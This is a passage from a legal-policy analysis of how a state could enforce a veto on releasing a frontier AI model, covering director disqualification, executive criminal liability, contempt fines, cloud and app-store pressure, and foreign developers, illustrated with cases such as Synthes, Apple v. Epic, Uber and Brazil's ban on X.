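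| SEC officer and director bar | Securities fraud, and conduct that shows the person is unfit | Any period, including life | A federal judge, or the SEC in its own proceedings | Contempt, if a judge imposed the bar |
| US bank removal order | Misconduct that harms the bank or its depositors or enriches the person, and that involves dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety | Permanent unless the regulator lifts it | The banking regulator, after a hearing | Up to 5 years in prison and a $1 million fine |

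The British competition order is the best model for a veto statute, because a company's breach of a regulatory rule triggers it without proof of fraud. The court must disqualify a director if both conditions in the table are met. When judging a director's fitness, it must consider whether the director contributed to the breach, suspected it and did nothing, or should have known about it.

A director therefore can't avoid disqualification simply by staying ignorant. HSF Kramer's *CMA win in competition director disqualification case* (2020) describes six estate agencies in Somerset that agreed on a minimum commission. The court disqualified Michael Martin, a director of one agency, for seven years, although he said he hadn't known about the agreement. Three directors from other agencies accepted bans of three to five years.

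Parliament has since extended these orders to companies that break certain rules for large digital platforms, and it could just as easily extend them to companies that break a release veto. But regulators may be slow to use such a power. This one dates from 2003, but according to the law firm Gowling WLG, the competition authority first used it in 2016, when a director accepted a five-year ban.

An SEC bar is a poor remedy when an executive releases a model despite a veto. The developer may have told investors the truth about the veto, in which case there is no fraud. The bar also covers only companies with public reporting duties, so the executive could keep running a private developer.

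US banking law has two features worth copying. A regulator can suspend a banker immediately if that is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors, and the banker then has ten days to ask a federal court to lift the suspension. A ban also covers the whole banking industry, so a banker removed from one bank can't join another. In case H, an agency with the same power over AI developers could suspend the chief executive on the second day, and whoever took over might be more willing to switch the model off. In case W, suspension would come too late for that model but could prevent another release in defiance of a veto.

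### Founders with voting control

A bar works best against a hired executive, who loses a salary and perhaps a career. A founder who controls the company's votes can keep most of their power without the title. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds roughly 60 percent of the votes at Meta, so if a court barred him from office, he could still choose the directors who appoint his replacement.

British law partly prevents a disqualified founder from running the company through someone else. A disqualified person can't take part in managing a company even indirectly, so a founder who gave the new chief executive orders would commit a crime. The court can also disqualify someone who was never a director, if an unfit director was following that person's instructions. But disqualification doesn't take away anyone's shares, and a new chief executive who knows that the founder can replace the board may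 do what the founder wants without being told.

The US banking rule is stricter, because a banker under a removal order may not vote for a director. A veto statute could include the same ban, or transfer the founder's votes to an independent trustee until the bar ends. The founder would keep the financial value of the shares, so the rule should be easier to defend in court than confiscation.

The SEC's settlement with Elizabeth Holmes shows why both parts matter. Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos, and in March 2018 the SEC accused her of deceiving investors about its technology. Without admitting the allegations, she accepted a ten-year bar from running public companies and gave up her voting control of Theranos. But the bar didn't cover Theranos, which was private, so she remained its chief executive until prosecutors charged her with fraud that June.

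Regulators may also hesitate to remove a founder whom investors consider indispensable. In September 2018 the SEC asked a court to bar Elon Musk from running public companies over his statements about taking Tesla private. Two days later the agency settled, and Musk gave up the chairmanship for at least three years but stayed on as chief executive. A frontier developer's investors would probably argue just as hard to keep its founder.

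The company's own board can remove an executive faster than any regulator can. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, 17 November 2023. But by Monday Microsoft had offered him a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees were threatening to leave. He was reinstated within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

That board had given only a vague explanation, which made its decision hard to defend. Directors who dismissed an executive for defying a veto could cite the veto as their reason and would have legal support. But the developer's board may well have approved the release, and directors who voted for it are unlikely to dismiss the person who carried it out. Even if they do, other companies can still hire the executive, and a rival might value someone who ships quickly.

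### Proving what an executive knew

Prosecutors usually struggle to show what a senior executive knew, because large companies make decisions in stages and the people at the top may leave few written traces. A release veto removes much of this difficulty if the committee delivers it in writing to the chief executive, the directors, the chief lawyer and whoever runs releases. The committee could identify the model by the hash of its files and require each recipient to sign for the notice.

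The legislature could make it an offense to knowingly defy a veto. Prosecutors would have to prove that a valid veto was in force, that the defendant knew about it, and that the defendant authorized or carried out the release. A signed receipt for the veto would nearly prove that the defendant knew about it.

Whether the statute says "knowingly" or "willfully" could decide some trials. In US law, acting knowingly normally means knowing the facts, such as that the committee vetoed this model. Acting willfully usually means also knowing that the conduct was unlawful. If the statute said "willfully", executives could say they had relied in good faith on their lawyers' opinion that the veto didn't bind them. A developer planning to defy a veto would have such an opinion ready, so the statute should say "knowingly".

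A release may involve directors who approve it, a chief executive who orders it, a product manager who sets the time and an engineer who opens access or uploads the files. Federal law treats someone who orders or deliberately helps with a crime as if they had committed it, so prosecutors could charge anyone in this chain who knew about the veto. They should concentrate on the directors who voted for the release and the executive who ordered it, because an engineer who refuses may be fired the same day and someone else can carry out the release.

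### Liability without knowledge

US law can also convict an executive who knew nothing. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer with the power to prevent a violation can be guilty of a minor offense for failing to do so. The doctrine comes mainly from food and drug law, where the officer faces up to a year in prison for a first violation. Three cases show how it developed:

- In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small company that had shipped mislabeled and substandard drugs. Joseph Dotterweich hadn't handled the shipments himself, but the Court held that he stood "in responsible relation to a public danger".
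- In *United States v. Park* (1975), John Park ran a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had warned him about rats in a warehouse, and he said he had trusted subordinates to deal with them. The Court upheld his conviction, for which he paid a fine of $250. It allowed that an officer who was truly powerless to prevent the violation would have a defense.
- In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld three-month jail sentences for Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. The government accepted that it had no evidence they had known the eggs were contaminated, but the trial judge had found them careless about conditions on their farms. One of the three appeals judges dissented, arguing that a prison sentence required proof of a guilty state of mind.

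A veto statute needs this doctrine less than food law does. A chief executive may not know about rats in one of the company's dozens of warehouses, but would almost certainly know about the launch of a flagship model. The doctrine would be more useful against less visible evasions, such as a sales team giving a vetoed model to selected customers or an affiliate relabeling it. A legislature could reserve prison for knowing defiance and impose fines or a short disqualification on senior officers who should have prevented a release they didn't know about. This would discourage executives from deliberately staying uninformed, without jailing anyone for another person's decision.

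### The bone cement trials

The Synthes case is probably the closest precedent for jailing executives over a release that their company knew it wasn't allowed to make. Synthes made devices for repairing bones. In 1999 it bought Norian, which had a cement that gradually turned into bone, and hoped to sell the cement for treating fractured vertebrae in elderly patients.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the cement for other parts of the body. Synthes needed the agency's permission to test it on patients for this use, and an employee estimated that a proper trial would take three years and cost about $1 million. At a meeting in November 2001, according to Kimes, the company decided instead to have a few surgeons perform 60 to 80 procedures and publish the results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Medical Device Maker Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2010),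 prosecutors later said that Synthes had deliberately chosen the illegal route, partly to reach the market before its competitors.

Synthes had several warnings. In 2002, researchers it funded found that small amounts of the cement caused large clots in human blood, and a pig injected with it died in less than 30 seconds. A surgeon who advised the company told executives that the plan amounted to human experimentation. That December the FDA cleared a new version for some spinal uses, but required the label to warn against using it for these fractures. Synthes still trained about 52 surgeons to use it for these fractures.

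Three patients died on the operating table between January 2003 and January 2004. Nobody proved that the cement had killed them, because two of the families requested no autopsy and the autopsy of the third patient was inconclusive. The company then stopped promoting the cement for these fractures but didn't recall it. A recall would have meant telling the FDA about the deaths. When an inspector arrived in May 2004, employees made false statements to him.

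A grand jury indicted the companies and four executives in June 2009. Each executive pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor as a responsible corporate officer, which didn't require him to admit he had known about the crime. They had hoped for probation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fourth ex-Synthes executive sentenced in illegal use of bone cements* (2011). But the judge, Legrome Davis, looked at what each man had done and said this was not a traditional case under *Park* "because the decision-makers are here".

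Davis sentenced Michael Huggins, who had led Synthes' North American business, and Thomas Higgins, who had led its spine division, to nine months each in prison, although the federal sentencing guidelines recommended no more than six. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011) reports that John Walsh, who had handled regulatory affairs, received five months and that each man had to pay $100,000. Richard Bohner, the vice president of operations, received eight months a few weeks later. According to MassDevice, Davis told Huggins that he was punishing him for decisions Huggins had "personally participated in".

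The companies had pleaded guilty the year before. They paid the maximum fines, $22.5 million for Norian and $669,800 for Synthes, and Synthes also had to sell Norian. The fines together equaled about two days of Synthes' 2011 sales. Kimes reports that Norian sold for $22 million, nearly enough to cover its fine. Johnson & Johnson then bought Synthes for about $20 billion, and its Synthes division became the exclusive distributor of the same cement.

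The prison terms made more of an impression than the fines. Pharmaceutical Processing World noted that the companies' $23 million in fines was far less than the $2.3 billion Pfizer had paid over its own marketing, but that the push for prison time had caught the industry's attention.

The case also shows how a company's top executive can avoid prosecution. The minutes of the 2001 meeting read only "Decision made not to pursue an IDE study" (an IDE is the FDA's permission for a trial). A manager told the grand jury that Hansjörg Wyss, the chief executive and main shareholder, had made the decision. Wyss declined to comment to Kimes on the central issues, and prosecutors never charged him. Kimes suggests this may be because he appears in documents only as someone who attended meetings and received emails. In the plea deal, the government also promised not to bring new criminal charges against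 Synthes employees. A veto delivered to the chief executive by name and a signed release decision would leave much less doubt about who was responsible.

### Making it a crime to ignore the regulator

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 takes a more gradual approach, which would suit a release veto that a government agency has to confirm. Failing to protect users isn't usually a crime under the Act. If the communications regulator, Ofcom, finds that a platform has broken its duties, it can issue a decision requiring the company to take specific steps by a deadline. For certain duties to protect children, a company that ignores such a decision without a reasonable excuse commits an offense. Its officers are also guilty if they consented to the failure, knowingly allowed it or caused it through neglect, and they face up to two years in prison.

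Ofcom can also require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand for information. If the company then commits an offense, such as giving false answers, that manager is guilty too unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Everyone therefore knows in advance whom prosecutors would charge. Britain's 2024 law on digital markets likewise makes officers guilty of certain company offenses if they consented to them, connived in them or allowed them through neglect, with the same two-year maximum sentence, according to Kangs Solicitors.

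Under a veto law built this way, executives would risk prison only if the model was released after the agency had confirmed the veto, so they would have a clear warning from a public body. The neglect standard would also cover a director who received the confirmed veto, learned of the planned release and did nothing.

### Criminal penalties in AI bills

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a US Senate bill, comes closest to making it a crime to release a model after a veto. Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it with four colleagues from both parties. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The head of that office could have prohibited a model's deployment, which is roughly the power a veto law would give to a committee.

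Section 9 of the bill, which the legislation database AGORA reproduces, set a maximum of ten years in prison for anyone who "knowingly deployed" a prohibited model. It also allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, including by open-source release, so it would have covered cases H and W.

The bill left a gap by defining deployment as an action by the developer, which for a frontier model is normally a company. An executive could argue that the company deployed the model and that he only approved a recommendation. Prosecutors could answer that he ordered or helped with the crime, but a statute would avoid the dispute by covering anyone who "authorizes, directs or carries out" a prohibited release. The bill lapsed without a vote on 3 January 2025, 15 days after its introduction.

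Other proposals have included criminal penalties for related conduct. The June 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, making it a crime to lie about safety procedures but not to ignore them. Legislators removed the perjury provision that August. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning trade in AI technology with China, with prison terms of up to 20 years taken from export-control law. The FRONTIER Act includes a criminal fine for willful violations. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on civil penalties against the company.

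A person who willfully violates existing export-control law can receive up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic's executives might have faced that risk in June 2026 if they had kept Claude Fable 5 online after the Commerce Department's directive, although they could have argued that remote access to a model isn't an export. Their quick compliance is therefore weak evidence that fines alone would have been enough to make them comply.

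### What is known about deterrence

The evidence that punishing executives deters others is thin. The main meta-analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), pools 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime and sorts them into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these.

Neither laws nor punitive sanctions had a significant deterrent effect on their own. Regulatory policy deterred companies, but not consistently across studies. Only combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The review recommends regular inspections that include some cooperation or education, backed by a range of other measures.

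This is a reason not to rely on prison alone, but it doesn't show that prison fails. Courts have jailed so few executives for regulatory offenses that researchers have little to study. The studies pooled in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues also cover very different kinds of misconduct, few of which resemble a single, public act of defiance. In *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), the criminologist John Braithwaite praised the review as careful and overdue but noted limits in the studies behind most of its tests. 3ie, an organization that assesses research on public policy, rates its confidence in the review as low.

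In a 1996 study, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students stories about managers who had a chance to break the law, and asked what they would do in the manager's place. Students who thought the act was seriously wrong mostly refused, whatever the likely punishment, while sanctions mattered more to those with weaker moral objections. An executive who sincerely believes that the committee is wrong, or that the world is safer if her company leads, may have few moral objections to defying it. The threat of punishment might therefore influence her, though students' answers about a story are weak evidence of how executives behave.

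Research on ordinary crime generally finds that the chance of punishment deters more than its severity. A public launch would leave little doubt that the release happened, but prosecutors might not charge a famous executive, and a jury might not convict. A law that reliably led to six months in prison would probably deter more than one that threatened ten years but was never enforced.

### Scapegoats, caution and delay

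Companies may identify someone to prosecutors who is less senior than the person who made the decision. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied deals from 2001 to 2014 in which US companies avoided conviction by cooperating with prosecutors. He found that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of these cases, and many of those charged were middle managers. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the only person the US government prosecuted was a former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

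A statute can reduce this risk by requiring the chief executive to sign each release decision and state that no veto is in force. British banks already have to give their regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the chief executive refuses to sign, her subordinates know that the release isn't authorized. If she signs falsely, prosecutors have a second charge that is easier to explain to a jury.

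Critics of personal liability also worry that frightened executives will hold back useful products. That is a serious problem when the law punishes negligence, because nobody can be sure in advance what a jury will call negligent. It is a smaller problem here, because the offense is releasing a model after receiving a veto. Executives can therefore tell before a release whether it would expose them to prison for this offense.

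Executives who can't safely ignore a veto may try harder to prevent one, perhaps by withholding bad test results from the committee or rushing its review. Norian and Synthes gave the FDA false information even though there was no formal prohibition to avoid. The penalties for knowingly misleading the committee should be about as heavy as those for openly defying it, so that executives don't gain by choosing deception instead.

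Executives could also move abroad, or direct the release from a country that won't extradite them. US prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018 over the company's diesel emissions fraud, but Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. Most leaders of American AI companies have their homes, staff and investors in the United States, so they would lose a great deal by leaving. The threat of prosecution is weaker against someone who already lives elsewhere.

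Criminal cases are slow, too. Huggins went to prison seven and a half years after the FDA inspector arrived at Synthes. A trial for knowing defiance should be simpler, because the veto and the release would both be on record, but appeals over free speech or the committee's powers could still take years. Immediate suspension is a better tool for the first week after a release, as is jail for contempt if a judge's order is already in force. Prosecution can still affect the decision to release if executives believe it will eventually come.

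Prosecution also depends on politics. A government that dislikes a company could threaten its executives with prison to win concessions on something else, which is another reason to limit the offense to defying a documented veto that a court can review. A friendly president could pardon them. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of defrauding investors. Presidents can't pardon state crimes, so a state offense would be a useful backup if federal law leaves room for one.

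## What if the developer ignores the order or is abroad?

A developer that has defied its safety committee may also defy a court. A US judge can fine the company every day until it obeys and jail the executives responsible, which should be enough to stop a hosted model if the developer's staff and money are in the country. A large company is less likely to refuse openly than to change something, announce that it has obeyed, and carry on much as before. If the developer is abroad and owns nothing in the country, the government can do little more than limit access to the model within its own borders.

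### Fines that grow until the developer obeys

Civil contempt is meant to make someone obey a court order, or to compensate whoever the disobedience hurt. The enforcer must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and there is no jury. The judge can set a daily fine or send someone to jail, but the fine or jail time must end when that person obeys. Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened, so the defendant gets the protections of a criminal trial, including proof beyond a reasonable doubt and, if the penalty is serious, a jury.

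In case H, the developer can end a daily fine by closing access to the model, so civil contempt is enough. Case W is harder. If the developer uploads the weights despite a judge's order, the violation is complete within hours and the developer can't undo it. A fine for the upload would therefore be a punishment, and a large one would need a criminal trial.

Announcing the amount of a fine in advance doesn't avoid this problem. In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had told a striking miners' union what it would pay for each further violation of an injunction, and the fines came to more than $64 million. The Supreme Court held that the $52 million due to public bodies was a criminal penalty, so the union was entitled to a jury trial.

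Daily fines can rise quickly. In 1988 the city of Yonkers, New York, refused to pass a housing ordinance it had agreed to in a desegregation case. A federal judge fined the city $100 on the first day and doubled the fine each day. An appeals court capped it at $1 million a day, and the city council gave in as the fine approached that limit. The judge had also fined individual council members $500 a day, but the Supreme Court held in *Spallone v. United States* (1990) that he should first have waited to see whether fining the city worked. Executives fined personally would cite that ruling, though it relied partly on the special position of legislators.

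In the earlier example, the vetoed model brings the hypothetical developer an extra $11 million a day. A fine that started at $1 million and doubled daily would exceed that amount on the fifth day and the developer's entire daily revenue on the eighth. By then the developer would owe $255 million in total.

### Who besides the company has to obey

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d)(2), an injunction binds the company, its officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, but only once they have actual notice of the order. The enforcer should therefore send the order directly to the people who run the servers. An engineer who has read it and keeps the model online risks being held personally in contempt, which is a good reason to refuse the chief executive's instructions to do so.

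The rule can also reach a cloud partner. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), record companies had a restraining order against the anonymous operators of a copy of the music site Grooveshark. Cloudflare, which helped direct visitors to the site, argued it was only providing an automatic service. A federal judge in New York held that the order bound Cloudflare because it knew about it and kept helping the operators. A cloud company that keeps serving a forbidden model after receiving the order would be in a similar position. The rule doesn't reach strangers who host published weights on their own.

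### How Apple obeyed and didn't

The best recent example of purely formal compliance comes from Epic Games' dispute with Apple over app payments. Epic, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over the App Store's rules. Epic lost most of the case, but in September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to stop prohibiting developers from including buttons, links and other "calls to action" that sent customers elsewhere to pay. The order took effect in January 2024, after Apple's appeals failed.

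The later rulings, which Apple (2026) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court, describe in detail how the company planned its response. In 2023 Apple compared two plans. The first charged no commission on outside purchases but tightly restricted the links. The second removed most of the restrictions but charged 27 percent. Apple combined the second plan's commission with the first plan's restrictions.

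Apple charged developers 27 percent when they sent customers to their own payment pages, three points less than its usual commission on purchases inside apps. Apple knew that developers would spend more than those three points processing the payments themselves. It required any "button" to match the background of the page, so it didn't look like a button, and it barred links from the places where customers were already choosing what to buy. Anyone who tapped a link saw a warning that Apple employees had discussed how to make "scarier". The judge found no evidence that any developer had chosen to send customers to its own payment page and pay the 27 percent.

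Epic went back to court two months after the order took effect. The hearing took nine days between May 2024 and February 2025, partly because Apple withheld internal documents under claims of attorney-client privilege, most of which it later withdrew or lost. On 30 April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt. She barred it from charging any commission on outside purchases, with immediate effect, and said she wouldn't consider a request to pause the order.

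She also asked federal prosecutors to investigate Apple and its vice president of finance, Alex Roman, for criminal contempt. She found that Roman "outright lied under oath", according to Courthouse News. She wrote that senior executive Phillip Schiller had argued for compliance, but chief executive Tim Cook had followed his finance team instead. A referral doesn't guarantee a prosecution, and the president can pardon criminal contempt, as Donald Trump did in 2017 for the former Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio.

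The civil order worked. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026) reports that Apple had collected nothing on these purchases in the United States since April 2025. But the order came more than 15 months after the injunction took effect, and it didn't make Apple hand over what it had earned by discouraging outside payments. Epic hadn't asked for a fine, and Apple had to pay only the costs caused by its privilege claims. The judge left prosecutors to decide whether Apple should lose the profits. A developer that kept a vetoed model online for 15 months would have had it on the market for most of its commercial life.

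The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. It reasoned that prohibiting something can include severely hindering it, as the 27 percent commission did. Two of the link restrictions violated the injunction's exact words, and the court held that violating its "spirit" was enough for the others. The court relied partly on *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949), in which the Supreme Court refused to excuse a company just because the injunction hadn't described its scheme.

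However, the Ninth Circuit reversed the permanent ban on commissions. Apple could never end the ban by complying, so it looked more like criminal punishment than civil pressure. The court told Gonzalez Rogers to work out a reasonable fee and said Apple should charge nothing until she had approved one.

Apple took the case to the Supreme Court, arguing that the injunction never mentioned commissions and that nobody can be in contempt without violating an order's clear terms. The Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to consider that question, but not Apple's complaint that the injunction protected millions of developers who weren't part of the case. Courthouse News' *Supreme Court takes Apple contempt fight over App Store fees* reports that the Ninth Circuit and the Supreme Court had both refused to pause the judge's order. In August, Justice Elena Kagan also refused to halt the proceedings over the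 fee.

The Justice Department agrees with Apple that the contempt finding is wrong on the 27 percent commission, but it supports other parts of the order (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Partially Backs Apple In Epic High Court Contempt Case*). Epic told the justices in November that Apple's standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Atkins, 2026, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia also support the contempt finding. They worry that, under a narrow reading, a violator could change its methods slightly and get the same result (Infobae, 2026, *32 estados de EE. UU. y Washington D. C. respaldaron a Epic*). The U.S. Supreme Court has scheduled argument for 11 January 2027 (docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026), so a decision will probably come by early July.

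A frontier developer could try something similar. If a judge ordered it not to "release" Model 5, it might open a "research preview" for a million testers. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, the judge could treat the preview as contempt because it defeats the order's purpose. If Apple wins, the enforcer might first have to get a new order that mentions previews. The order, like the statute, should therefore define release as any access by outsiders other than safety testers, and require a sworn report within days on who still has access. This wording would help even if Apple loses, because the judge wouldn't need a long hearing on what the order meant.

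### Cutting off what the developer needs

The state can also put pressure on a developer through the other companies and agencies that it depends on.

| What the state withholds | Effect in case H | Effect in case W | Who else bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud servers | Can end the service within hours if the developer rents its servers | Can close the developer's own posting | Customers using the developer's older models |
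| New chips | Little at first, because the existing servers keep working | Slows the next model | Chip suppliers |
| App store listings | Stops new installations, but the website and API still work | Almost none | People who want the app for the developer's other models |
| Payment services | Stops many subscriptions, though large customers can pay by bank transfer | Little, because the weights are free | Subscribers to other products |
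| Government contracts | Reduces revenue over months | The same | Agencies that rely on the models |
| Approval of the next model | Delays future revenue | The same | Users waiting for a better or safer model |

The fastest way to stop a vetoed model is through the cloud servers that run it. Perez proposes an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure layer, which would let an authority go directly to the host. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, but Google owns large data centers, so there isn't always a host independent of the developer. An order should name the vetoed model and leave the rest of the developer's account alone if the host can separate them. Otherwise, it could cut off thousands of businesses that use the developer's lawful models.

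Barring a developer from government contracts takes longer to hurt it. In November 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts over its conduct in the Deepwater Horizon disaster. BP kept its existing contracts, and the suspension ended in March 2014, when the company accepted independent monitoring of its ethics and safety practices. Suspension is weak against a developer that sells mostly to private customers, and an agency that depends on the developer may be reluctant to impose it.

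Withholding approval of the next model is more promising, because it can still put pressure on the developer after the weights are public. A statute could bar the committee from clearing any new model until the developer has withdrawn the vetoed one, paid its fines and funded any court-ordered defensive work. If the next model would also earn an extra $11 million a day, a 120-day delay would cost the developer about $1.3 billion, as much as it gained from releasing the vetoed model in the earlier example.

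The Federal Reserve imposed a similar restriction on Wells Fargo in February 2018, after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. It barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management, and the limit lasted more than seven years. But banks depend on their regulators every day, and a developer that has ignored one veto might also ignore the hold on its next model. The hold should at least exempt security fixes for models already in use.

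Officials should apply all of this pressure through written orders that the developer can challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had stated a valid First Amendment claim. A developer could bring a similar claim if officials privately told its bank or cloud host to drop it.

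### Uber's week in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco. California required a $150 permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and 20 other companies had one. Uber claimed it didn't need a permit because a person sat behind the wheel and monitored the car. On the day of the launch, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told Uber to stop. Two days later, the attorney general threatened to seek an injunction, but Uber kept driving.

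On 21 December the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber ended the program the same day. Uber could dispute whether its cars were legally "autonomous", but no car could lawfully use public roads without a registration, so the department didn't have to win the argument over permits first. The service was only a week old, so hardly anyone in California depended on it.

The next day, Uber put the cars on trucks to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. California's permit might not have prevented the crash, and Uber had obtained one in 2017. But by moving, Uber had shifted some of the risk of its tests to people in a state with weaker rules. An AI developer can move a service to servers elsewhere without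 transporting any equipment, and people in the state it left might still be able to use the model.

### Brazil's ban on X

Brazil got a much larger company to comply, but caused the public much more disruption. In 2024 X, Elon Musk's social network, refused orders from Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X closed its Brazilian office on 17 August, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. On 30 August, after X missed a deadline to name a new representative, Moraes ordered internet providers to block the platform nationwide.

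Anyone who evaded the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country, faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Moraes had also frozen the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Musk's company SpaceX. In September the court took about 18 million reais from X's and Starlink's accounts to cover X's fines.

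Some users regained access on 18 September, when X changed the network services it used, and Moraes added a fine of 5 million reais a day. Within days X began to comply. It blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid the remaining fines, for a total of about 28.6 million reais, or roughly $5 million. Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October, 39 days after ordering it.

The penalties came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Losing the market probably mattered more than the fines, because X had more than 20 million users in Brazil and $5 million is a small sum for a company of its size. Those users lost a major source of news and discussion during the campaign for local elections. SpaceX's money also went toward the debts of a business that its other shareholders didn't own, which a US court would be much less willing to allow.

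Brazil's method could work against a hosted model if the developer values the country's customers. It would do little against published weights.

### Orders that claim to apply everywhere

Even a developer that obeys a national order might keep serving the model from another country. Whether a court can forbid that depends partly on how widely other countries share the court's objection.

In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a worldwide order against Google. A small technology company in British Columbia had accused a former distributor of selling copies of its products. The distributor ignored court orders and left the province but kept selling online. Google removed 345 of the distributor's web pages from Canadian search results, but the distributor moved its products to new pages. The Court held that Google had to remove the distributor's websites from its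 results everywhere because most of the sales were to customers outside Canada, and noted that Google hadn't shown that obeying would break another country's law.

The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). EU law lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them. France's privacy regulator, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for not removing such results from its sites worldwide. The court held that EU law required removal only within the EU, and measures to discourage people there from finding the results through foreign versions of the search engine. It pointed out that many countries don't recognize this right, or balance privacy against access to information differently. National authorities could still order worldwide removal after weighing those interests.

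A developer would compare a release veto to the French case, because other countries might have no similar law. The enforcer would answer that a domestic ban would protect very little, since a model that helps people attack computer networks can harm the country from anywhere. That is a good reason for a worldwide order, but courts in other countries don't have to accept it. In November 2017 a federal judge in California ruled that Google didn't have to follow the Canadian order in the United States. A developer with nothing in the country that issued the order would have less reason to obey than Google, which had a business in Canada to protect.

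### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected billions of photos from the internet and sells police forces a tool that identifies people by their faces. European regulators decided that it had broken privacy law by collecting Europeans' photos without permission. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company hadn't complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to about €96 million.

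Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that EU law doesn't apply to it. It didn't file an objection to the Dutch fine, so it lost the right to appeal, but the Dutch authorities still had to find assets to seize. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that European regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans against the company.

Clearview did appeal Britain's £7.5 million fine. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator had no jurisdiction over services to foreign police. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did, and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of the appeal.

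The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was investigating whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable for the continuing violations. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face arrest if they traveled to Europe. The risk of arrest might inconvenience an executive who does business there, but it wouldn't stop the company.

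American claimants got further because they could sue Clearview where it operates. In 2022 the company settled a case in Illinois by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. It couldn't afford a large cash payment in a separate class action, so it settled by giving the claimants a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. A federal judge in Chicago approved that settlement in March 2025.

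### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, days after the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, Italy's privacy regulator asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

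The chatbot's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, so new users couldn't easily install it. But people who already had the app could keep using it, and many users could still reach the website. DeepSeek's published weights also stayed available, as in South Korea, so the order made the service less convenient to reach but didn't take the models out of use.

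The same regulator had more success with OpenAI. It issued a similar order over ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within a day. The company restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way to object to training on personal data. OpenAI had more to lose in Europe and seems to have wanted a good relationship with its regulators.

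DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition regulator, which closed a separate investigation in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot could give false answers. Adding a warning was far easier for DeepSeek than changing how it handled data. A foreign developer may comply with a small request and still refuse to withdraw its most valuable model.

### When the developer has no assets or staff in the country

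A state usually can't collect a fine through the courts of a foreign developer's home country. US courts don't generally enforce foreign fines, and the main international treaty on recognizing foreign judgments, completed in 2019, excludes administrative matters. Judgments that compensate private victims are easier to enforce abroad, so a veto law should let people injured by a release that violates the veto sue for damages, although this helps only after the model has hurt someone.

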